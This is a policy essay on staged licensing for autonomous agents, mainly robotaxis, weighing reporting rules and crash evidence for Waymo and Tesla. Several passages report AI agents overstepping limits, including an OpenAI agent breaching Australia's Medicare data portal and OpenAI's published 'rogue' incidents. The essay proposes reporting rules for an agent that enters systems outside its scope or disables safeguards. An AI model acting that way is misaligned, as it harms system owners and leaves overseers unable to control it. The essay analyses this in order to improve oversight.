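California requires each car to keep at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision but sets no minimum for the period afterwards, which is when the Cruise car dragged the woman. The DMV can ask for more data, but a better rule would also cover the time from the collision until someone has checked the scene and made the car safe.

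A licence could also require the agent to send a copy of its logs to an independent store, where the holder can't alter them. Companies will object that the logs contain trade secrets and passengers' personal data. Encrypting the logs and letting the authority open them only after an incident could meet much of that objection. The holder should also have to give a signed written account of every injury and every movement of the car that it knows about, so that the authority doesn't depend on a working internet connection during a meeting to learn what happened.

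Regulators can also learn about incidents from employees. If the licence had given Cruise's staff a protected way to contact the DMV directly, any of more than 100 people could have reported the dragging.

Harsh penalties for every incident would give companies a reason to hide them. The authority should therefore punish concealment much more severely than a promptly reported mistake, but prompt reporting shouldn't be a reason to let a dangerous agent continue operating.

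### China's freeze on robotaxi permits

China stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles across the industry in April 2026 in response to Baidu's Wuhan outage, according to *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, a Bloomberg story in The Star. Companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new test projects or expand to new cities. The story relied on unnamed sources, and The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports* says Reuters could not immediately verify it.

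Baidu's Wuhan service stopped during the investigation. The freeze also applied to Pony AI and WeRide, two rivals that had no part in the outage, though they kept their existing services running. Their shares fell about 2 per cent on the news, and Baidu's fell as much as 3.9 per cent.

The freeze lasted about three months. The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) reported in July that permits were gradually resuming in some cities, after an industry-wide safety review ended in late June. One of the first new permits let Momenta run trials in Shenzhen. By late October, Xpeng had permission to carry paying passengers in its robotaxis in Guangzhou, and a Volkswagen joint venture had a road-test licence in Hefei, according to China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026).

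Neither the terms on which permits resumed nor an official finding on the outage's cause appears to be public. Outsiders therefore can't tell what the review required companies to fix, or whether any company failed it.

A short freeze was reasonable because other companies' cars might have had the same weakness, and it prevented expansion while letting healthy services continue. But it gave companies with better fallbacks no advantage over those with worse ones. Freezes also aren't always a response to a safety problem. China had also frozen approvals for several months from late 2024, after Wuhan residents protested that robotaxis would take taxi drivers' jobs.

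A better freeze would have published conditions for exemption. The authority could stop all expansion for 30 days, then exempt any company that demonstrated what its whole fleet does when the servers fail. Careful companies could resume expanding quickly, and the authority would learn which fleets shared the fault.

### What to report, when and to whom

A reporting duty needs a trigger, a deadline and a list of recipients. California's deployment rules set different deadlines for different events:

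| Event | When the company must tell the DMV |
|---|---|
| Crash | On the federal timetable, which allows five days for the most serious crashes |
| Safety defect | The day it files its report with NHTSA |
| Police notice | Within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as a priority |
| Car stuck in a traffic lane until a person intervenes | At the end of the quarter |

Companies must also report when there were no crashes or stuck cars in a reporting period, so the DMV can't mistake a missing report for a clean record. The requirement to report stuck cars is recent. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) explains that the department had heard of driverless cars stopping in the road in 2021 and 2022, when companies did not have to report them.

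Quarterly reporting is too slow for a mass outage. If 100 cars blocked city streets on 1 January, the company's report would not be due until 31 March. The DMV can demand information sooner, but only if it hears about the outage from someone else. A licence should require an immediate report whenever more than a set number of cars stop at once.

Developers of software agents generally hold no licence that sets such duties. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but nobody told the Australian government until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026), the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

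OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents by mid-October, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). Voluntary publication is useful, but it lets the company decide which incidents to publish and how long to wait. Data-breach laws don't fully solve this problem, because they usually require the organisation whose data was exposed to report the breach, and it can't report a breach it hasn't noticed.

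A licence for a software agent could include these terms:

- The holder must report whenever the agent enters a system outside its licensed scope, disables a safeguard or makes a harmful error that takes effect. It must report even if it has found no damage.
- The first report is due within 24 hours of anyone who works for the holder learning of the event, even if the cause is still unknown. A full account is due within ten days.
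- The holder must tell the authority and the owner of the affected system at the same time, including an owner in another country.
- It must tell the people affected if they may need to protect themselves, for instance by changing a password.
- If the fault may lie in a shared model, the holder must warn the model's developer, who must warn its other customers.

Under these terms, Australia would have heard about the breach within a day of OpenAI's staff noticing it. If nobody at the company noticed for weeks, a reporting deadline would not have helped, so the licence would also have to require monitoring that detects such breaches.

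### Permission that lapses with its evidence

A California deployment permit lasts until the DMV suspends or revokes it, or the company gives it up. Testing permits last two years. The DMV proposed cutting this to one year to have more frequent contact with companies, but kept the two-year term after hearing from the industry. Either permit can remain valid after the evidence for it has gone out of date.

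*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, published in November 2026, proposes a system in which an agent's authority shrinks automatically when the evidence for it no longer holds. A piece of evidence e counts at time t only if

Valid(e, t) ∧ Applicable(e, Xₜ)

where Xₜ is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. The first condition fails if, for example, a test certificate expires. The second fails if the certificate is still in date but the agent now faces conditions that the test didn't cover.

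The person or organisation that authorises the agent sets a limit on its authority. Software then works out how much of that authority the current evidence supports. The agent can regain authority when new evidence arrives, but never beyond the original limit.

The paper's main example is an agent that trades shares. Suppose it was tested for normal markets, and prices then start to swing violently. The evidence from those tests no longer applies, even though the agent hasn't changed, so the system might lower its trading limits, require human approval or restrict it to making recommendations. Each change in authority gets a new number. If the system approved an order under number 41 and the agent's authority shrinks before the order goes out, the number becomes 42, and a checkpoint in front of the broker rejects the old approval.

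This would improve on a permit that continues by default, but the evidence for it so far comes from scripted tests with a simulated broker. In those tests, the software was able to reduce authority, restore it and block outdated orders. The tests can't show how well it would work in a hospital or on the road.

False alarms could be a serious problem. Suppose the licence for the hospital's booking agent depends on 20 automatic checks, and each wrongly fails on one working day in 1,000. The chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2 per cent. That is about five false alarms in a year of 250 working days. If the evidence really lapses only once every two years, staff will see about ten false alarms for each real one and may learn to override every alarm.

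The cost of each alarm depends on what the agent loses. A day's stoppage costs the clerks 12 hours of work, and a day of prior review only four. The licence should therefore match each loss to the evidence that has lapsed:

| Evidence that lapses | What happens to the booking agent |
|---|---|
| The model is no longer the version the hospital tested | It returns to prior review |
| Clerks haven't finished the month's random reviews | It returns to prior review after a week's grace |
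| Nobody has tested the backup for 90 days | It may make no more than ten changes an hour |
| The record of its actions stops working | It starts no new tasks |

Interrupting an agent partway through a task can itself do harm, so any reduction in its authority should normally take effect between tasks. A robotaxi, for example, should normally finish its current trip first.

Someone also has to decide what counts as a lapse. In the paper's scheme, whoever authorises the agent sets the ceiling, and the policy for granting authority based on evidence can include a regulator's requirements. If the licence holder controlled both, it could loosen any trigger it found inconvenient. It could also leave out a dependency. For example, if it didn't record that the tests assumed a certain number of clerks, cutting staff wouldn't trigger anything.

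The authority should approve the triggers and the list of what each piece of evidence assumes. The licence holder could tighten a trigger without permission but would need the authority's approval to loosen one. The licence should also cover delays by the authority. If evidence lapses only because the authority is late with an inspection, the agent could keep its current permission for another 30 days, provided it has caused no serious incident.

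## Whether staged licensing has made deployment safer

Stages, reports and automatic lapses take time and money, so an authority that imposes them should want to know whether they prevent harm. That question is easy to confuse with whether the licensed system is safe. Waymo's crash record can't show whether its cars crash rarely because California made the company qualify in stages or because the company is so careful that it would have done just as well without a permit.

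### A study that could show the licence's effect

The most reliable test would randomly assign some agents to staged permission and others to full permission from the start, then compare the harm they cause. There are too few robotaxi companies for such a test, and no state is likely to let a randomly chosen group of them skip the stages.

A more realistic study would track crash rates before and after one state tightened its rules, and compare them with rates in states that kept their old rules. California's April 2026 rules make such a study possible. Researchers would have to include every company, even those that gave up or never applied, and count the crashes that human drivers had while safer cars were waiting for permits.

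Waymo's cars now have about 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. If staged licensing cut that rate by a quarter, a study comparing states with and without it would need roughly 320 million miles of driving in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Waymo had not driven that many miles in total by June 2026.

For prescriptions, a state could run a randomised experiment within the licence. Once Utah was satisfied that an AI could move to retrospective review, it could randomly choose half of the next renewals to stay under prior review and move the rest. If patients in both groups did equally well, prior review was probably adding little protection by then, at least against common harms.

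### Waymo's record against human drivers

The largest dataset comes from Waymo itself. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company uses police records from the same areas to estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. The estimate leaves out freeways, gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, and adjusts for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that people never report to the police.

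| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction, with 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95 per cent (85 to 99) |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82 per cent (79 to 85) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82 per cent (77 to 85) |
| Pedestrian crash with injury | 93 | 7 | 93 per cent (85 to 97) |
| Cyclist crash with injury | 65 | 9 | 86 per cent (74 to 94) |
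| Motorcycle crash with injury | 43 | 8 | 82 per cent (64 to 92) |

These intervals are somewhat too narrow because they include uncertainty in the crash counts but not in the human benchmark. The method comes from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's own researchers, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, which covered the first 56.7 million miles.

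Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it has driven too few miles. Its total is slightly short of the 275 million miles that RAND calculated even a fleet with no deaths would need to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers. In The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, Koopman says the company needs about a billion miles. Human drivers would cause about 11 deaths over that distance at the national rate RAND used, and if a fleet caused half as many, the difference would be only just statistically significant.

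### An independent check

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares Waymo with human drivers. The three researchers wrote it for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. Two of them had earlier written a checklist for such studies with Waymo's researchers, but they did this analysis without the company.

The main difficulty was that robotaxi companies had to report almost any contact to the federal government, while people report only fairly serious crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read companies' written accounts of 977 incidents from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They dropped incidents that weren't crashes, happened off public roads or occurred while a human was driving. Of the 736 left, they judged that only 22 per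 cent were or might be worth reporting. Waymo's cars, which drove about 50 million miles without a human, were involved in 64 of these.

| Type of crash | Waymo's crashes | Rate compared with human drivers', with 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 68 per cent lower (60 to 75 lower) |
| Somebody injured | 14 | 81 per cent lower (68 to 89 lower) |
| Waymo's car hit the one in front | 2 | 91 per cent lower (63 to 98 lower) |
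| Another vehicle hit Waymo's from behind | 13 | 40 per cent lower (65 lower to 3 higher) |
| No other vehicle involved | 4 | 85 per cent lower (60 to 94 lower) |
| Cyclist involved | 3 | 19 per cent higher (62 lower to 269 higher) |

Teoh and colleagues' 81 per cent reduction in injury crashes is almost the same as Waymo's 82 per cent, although the underlying rates are very different. Waymo counts 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its cars and 3.77 for human drivers, while Teoh and colleagues count 0.28 and 1.49. Waymo includes every reported injury to anyone in the crash, whereas Teoh and colleagues left out incidents too minor to interest the police. Waymo also raises the human rate by adjusting for unreported crashes and giving more weight to busy districts. The agreement could be accidental only if both methods were wrong by about the same factor, so the overall reduction is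 probably real.

The figures for single cities and single types of crash are less reliable. For San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and the independent benchmark is 1.27, partly because the independent one also covers Oakland and other surrounding places. The two sources reach opposite conclusions about crashes involving cyclists, but one source has data on only three such crashes, and its human benchmark includes suburbs where few people cycle.

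### What critics say about the comparison

The newness of Waymo's cars can explain only a little of their safety advantage over human-driven cars. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics think the advantage mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking, because Waymo compares new cars full of sensors with an ageing human fleet. But a study of insurance claims by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo found 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo than for human-driven cars generally, and 90 per cent fewer than for those from model years 2018 to 2021.

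A better objection is that many of the cars were empty, so fewer people could get hurt. Nobody was inside the Waymo car in 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that, across all companies, driverless cars' more serious crashes injured somebody less often than comparable human crashes did, and that empty cars accounted for about 42 per cent of the difference. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes in which airbags deployed fell by the same 82 per cent. That is good evidence that its cars crash less, but the reduction in injuries would probably shrink somewhat if every robotaxi carried passengers.

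The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues point out that beating it doesn't make a car "safe", because a sober, attentive person would beat it too. Waymo also hasn't driven much in snow. Koopman adds that safety dashboards can work as publicity that plays down traffic jams and unusual failures. The cars that blocked San Francisco's streets during the blackout would not appear in crash counts unless somebody hit them.

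### California compared with Arizona and Texas

All this is good evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than the average driver where they operate. It is weak evidence that permits made them safer, because Waymo also checks each software release against an internal safety case, and nobody knows how careful it would have been without a regulator. Cruise also held California's permits when one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and it lost them afterward.

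The figures from Teoh and colleagues allow a crude comparison between states. From 2021 to 2024, California required staged permits, while Arizona and Texas had no comparable system.

| City | Waymo's crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 |

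Waymo had 31 crashes each in California and Arizona, but it drove fewer miles in California, so its crash rate there was about a third higher. With counts this small, the true rate in California could be anywhere from 19 per cent lower than Arizona's to more than twice as high. San Francisco's streets are also harder to drive than those of suburban Phoenix. Comparing Waymo with human drivers in the same city should help account for that difference, but police practice also varies. Arizona's threshold for reporting damage was $300, compared with $1,000 in California, which would make human drivers in Phoenix appear to crash more often.

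Even with better data, comparing states could miss a permit's benefits. If a company fixes a fault to satisfy California and installs the same software everywhere, people in Phoenix benefit too. Comparing California with Arizona would then show no difference and wrongly suggest that the permit did nothing.

### Tesla's shorter record

Tesla's robotaxis have a much shorter record. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026) reported in July 2026 the company's claim that they had driven more than 380,000 miles without a human supervisor or a "notable" incident. By mid-October the figure was 3.11 million miles since January with no injuries, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*.

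By the rule of three, Tesla's 3.11 million miles without an injury crash are consistent with a rate of up to about one injury crash per million miles. Even that upper limit is well below Waymo's benchmark for human drivers. The mileage is too small to show whether Tesla's cars are safer or less safe than Waymo's, because a fleet with Waymo's rate would have about a one in eight chance of driving that far without an injury crash.

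The 3.11 million miles are less impressive given the conditions. AutoGuide reports that the driverless service keeps to slow streets and parking lots within a limited area, and that the total excludes miles driven with a safety monitor on board. The federal database lists 43 crashes involving Tesla's robotaxis, but some of those cars had monitors, so dividing the crashes by the miles would not give a meaningful rate. UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* reports that the car was doing 1 mph or less before half of the crashes, and that the highest speed was 29 mph.

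Tesla runs its purpose-built robotaxi, the Cybercab, without a driver in Austin, but tests it with a human driver in states where it has no driverless permit. Companies that can choose where to start will often start where the rules are lightest, possibly with less mature systems. A higher crash rate in a permissive state might therefore reflect which companies went there, even if the rules made no difference.

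### Graduated licences for teenagers

The best evidence that staged licensing can reduce crashes comes from human drivers. Under graduated licensing, a teenager first drives with an adult, then alone but usually not late at night or with several young passengers, and finally without special limits. States and countries introduced these schemes at different times, and millions of people went through them, so researchers could compare crashes across places and years, which they can't yet do for robotaxis.

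*Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers*, a Cochrane review by Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling (2011), covered 34 studies. In the first year of a scheme, crashes among 16-year-olds typically fell by 15.5 per cent overall, and crashes with injuries fell by 21 per cent. The studies differed too much to pool, but their results were in the same direction.

These figures count crashes per head of population, so they fall if teenagers drive less, even if nobody drives better. Less driving still saves lives. An authority that confines an agent to a few streets or a few drugs should expect the same kind of benefit, but should not take it as proof that the agent has improved.

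Masten, Foss and Marshall (2011), in *Graduated Driver Licensing and Fatal Crashes Involving 16- to 19-Year-Old Drivers*, looked at what happened later. They compared American states with strong schemes to those with none, using fatal crashes from 1986 to 2007:

| Driver's age | Fatal crashes under a strong scheme, with 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|
| 16 | 26 per cent fewer (16 to 35 fewer) |
| 17 | 9 per cent fewer (17 fewer to 1 more) |
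| 18 | 12 per cent more (1 to 23 more) |
| 19 | 5 per cent more (2 fewer to 13 more) |
| All four ages | 3 per cent fewer (8 fewer to 3 more) |

Across the four ages combined, the study could not show that strong schemes prevented fatal crashes. One explanation is that most states applied the stages only to people under 18, so some teenagers waited until they turned 18 and then drove alone with little practice. Another is that limits on driving at 16 and 17 left people with less experience at 18. The study couldn't separate these explanations. New Jersey applies its stages to new drivers up to 21, and an evaluation there found fewer crashes at both 17 and 18, which fits the first explanation.

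Companies can avoid needing a licence by moving to another state or by describing a system as driver assistance that a human supervises. An evaluation should therefore count harm wherever the agent operates. It should also continue long enough after the last stage to show whether the harm was only postponed.

Other parts of the comparison with teenage drivers are weaker. Teenagers improve with practice and age, whereas an agent improves only if somebody changes it or lets it learn. Agents in a fleet also share the same faults, unlike teenagers, who make separate mistakes, but a company can correct every copy after a single crash.

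### What happened after early permission for cancer drugs

The FDA's accelerated approval programme shows what can go wrong when permission comes before the full evidence. Since 1992 the agency has allowed some drugs for serious diseases onto the market based on an indirect sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. The programme has done real good. For example, the leukaemia drug imatinib reached patients this way in 2001 and was a great success.

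*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs, granted from 2013 to 2017, for more than five years each. In 20 of them (43 per cent), a later trial showed that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life. The FDA converted 29 to regular approval, at least nine of them without such evidence. Ten had been withdrawn, and seven had no final decision yet.

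The follow-up trials often ran late. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department found 104 applications with unfinished confirmatory trials, 35 of which had at least one trial past its original completion date. Four were more than five years late. A company already selling a drug has little reason to hurry a trial that could end those sales, and patients have little reason to join a trial where they might not get a drug their doctor can already prescribe.

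Regulators didn't always withdraw a permission quickly after bad results either. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A large trial found no benefit in 2019, but the company contested withdrawal and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023. In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. The law also requires companies to report progress every six months and gives the agency a faster procedure for withdrawal.

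An AI's agreement with doctors, like a shrinking tumour, is an indirect sign of benefit. Utah's early results on agreement are encouraging, but they don't show whether patients end up healthier. Before an authority loosens supervision, it should have a follow-up study designed, funded and recruiting, while some patients are still getting ordinary care and can serve as a comparison. Permission to operate under looser supervision should also expire on a fixed date unless the company has delivered the study's results, so that the authority doesn't have to overcome the company's opposition to end it.

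### Sandboxes and the things their evaluators count

Utah's agreement is a regulatory sandbox, a type of scheme used longest in finance. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding*, studied the sandbox that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened in 2016. Firms that entered raised about 15 per cent more capital over the next two years than comparable firms, and were about 50 per cent more likely to raise any. The authority's 2017 review reported that about 90 per cent of the first group to finish testing were continuing towards a wider launch.

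Results on investment and survival are useful to a government that wants new firms, but they don't show whether customers lost less money. A harmful product could attract investors as easily as a good one. Survival is an especially poor measure of safety, since a sandbox that removed dangerous firms would have a lower survival rate.

The legal services sandbox that Utah's Supreme Court set up in 2020 came closer to measuring safety by recording complaints of harm, roughly one for every several thousand services. But a client who gets bad legal advice may never find out, just as a patient may not connect a fall with the wrong dose of a blood-pressure drug. Evaluators would learn more if independent experts checked a random sample of cases, along with a random sample handled by ordinary lawyers or doctors.

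### What licensing costs

A licence that delays a safe system causes harm, even though nobody can identify the people harmed. By Waymo's figures, its cars avoid about 3.1 injury crashes for every million miles they drive in place of human drivers, so a rule that kept such a fleet from driving 6 million miles would allow about 19 more injury crashes. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), a RAND modelling study, found that introducing cars only slightly better than human drivers, and improving them in use, usually saves more lives than waiting for nearly perfect ones.

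That argument applies to cars that are already safer than human drivers, and the authority doesn't know in advance which ones are. Suppose a bad fleet has twice the human rate of injury crashes, or about 3.8 extra per million miles. A licence that merely delayed every fleet by 6 million miles would reduce injuries only if more than 45 per cent of fleets were bad. If the stages also identified bad fleets and kept them off the road, and each would otherwise have driven another 50 million miles before anyone stopped it, the licence would reduce injuries if more than about 8 per cent were bad.

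Staged licensing's effect on safety depends mostly on whether the stages separate safe fleets from unsafe ones. A stage that every applicant passes only delays deployment. The effect also depends on how quickly the authority would stop an unsafe fleet without the stages, so good monitoring after deployment makes long early stages less necessary.

So far the delays have affected a small share of traffic. In 2024 Waymo drove 13.5 million miles in San Francisco, while people drove about 10 billion in the wider urban area. The New Republic reports that injuries in the city barely changed, from 2,896 in 2023 to 2,907 in 2025. Delays will matter more if robotaxi use grows. New York City recently let Waymo's testing permit expire. A refusal is worse than a slow stage because it also produces no evidence.

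Staged licensing burdens small firms more, since they have to write the same safety case with fewer engineers. California's mileage thresholds are probably not the main burden. At an average of 15 mph, 50,000 miles takes about 3,300 hours, and safety drivers at $50 an hour would cost about $170,000. That is a small sum for a company building robotaxis, and months of waiting may cost it more. The British sandbox suggests that an authority can offset some of the burden on small firms, because the gain in funding was larger for smaller and younger firms.

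Regulators' dependence on applicants' data is harder to fix. Teoh and colleagues could use mileage only from Waymo, which publishes its figures voluntarily, because no national rule requires companies to do so. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that inconsistent data leave no common standard for judging companies' safety claims. Companies also write the accounts of their own crashes and can withhold parts of them as confidential. Jang used a language model to identify from these accounts which vehicle had hit the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only seven. Jang attributes this to the model following the company's framing of events. That framing may also influence people who read the accounts.

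Teoh and colleagues recommend that every company report its miles by month, place and type of supervision, and that the federal database describe damage and injuries in standard terms. They spent much of their study removing duplicates and reading narratives by hand, which won't be possible as fleets grow. A licence can require such reports, and California already collects mileage from its permit holders. If Arizona and Texas collected the same figures in the same form, researchers could at least compare companies and states fairly.
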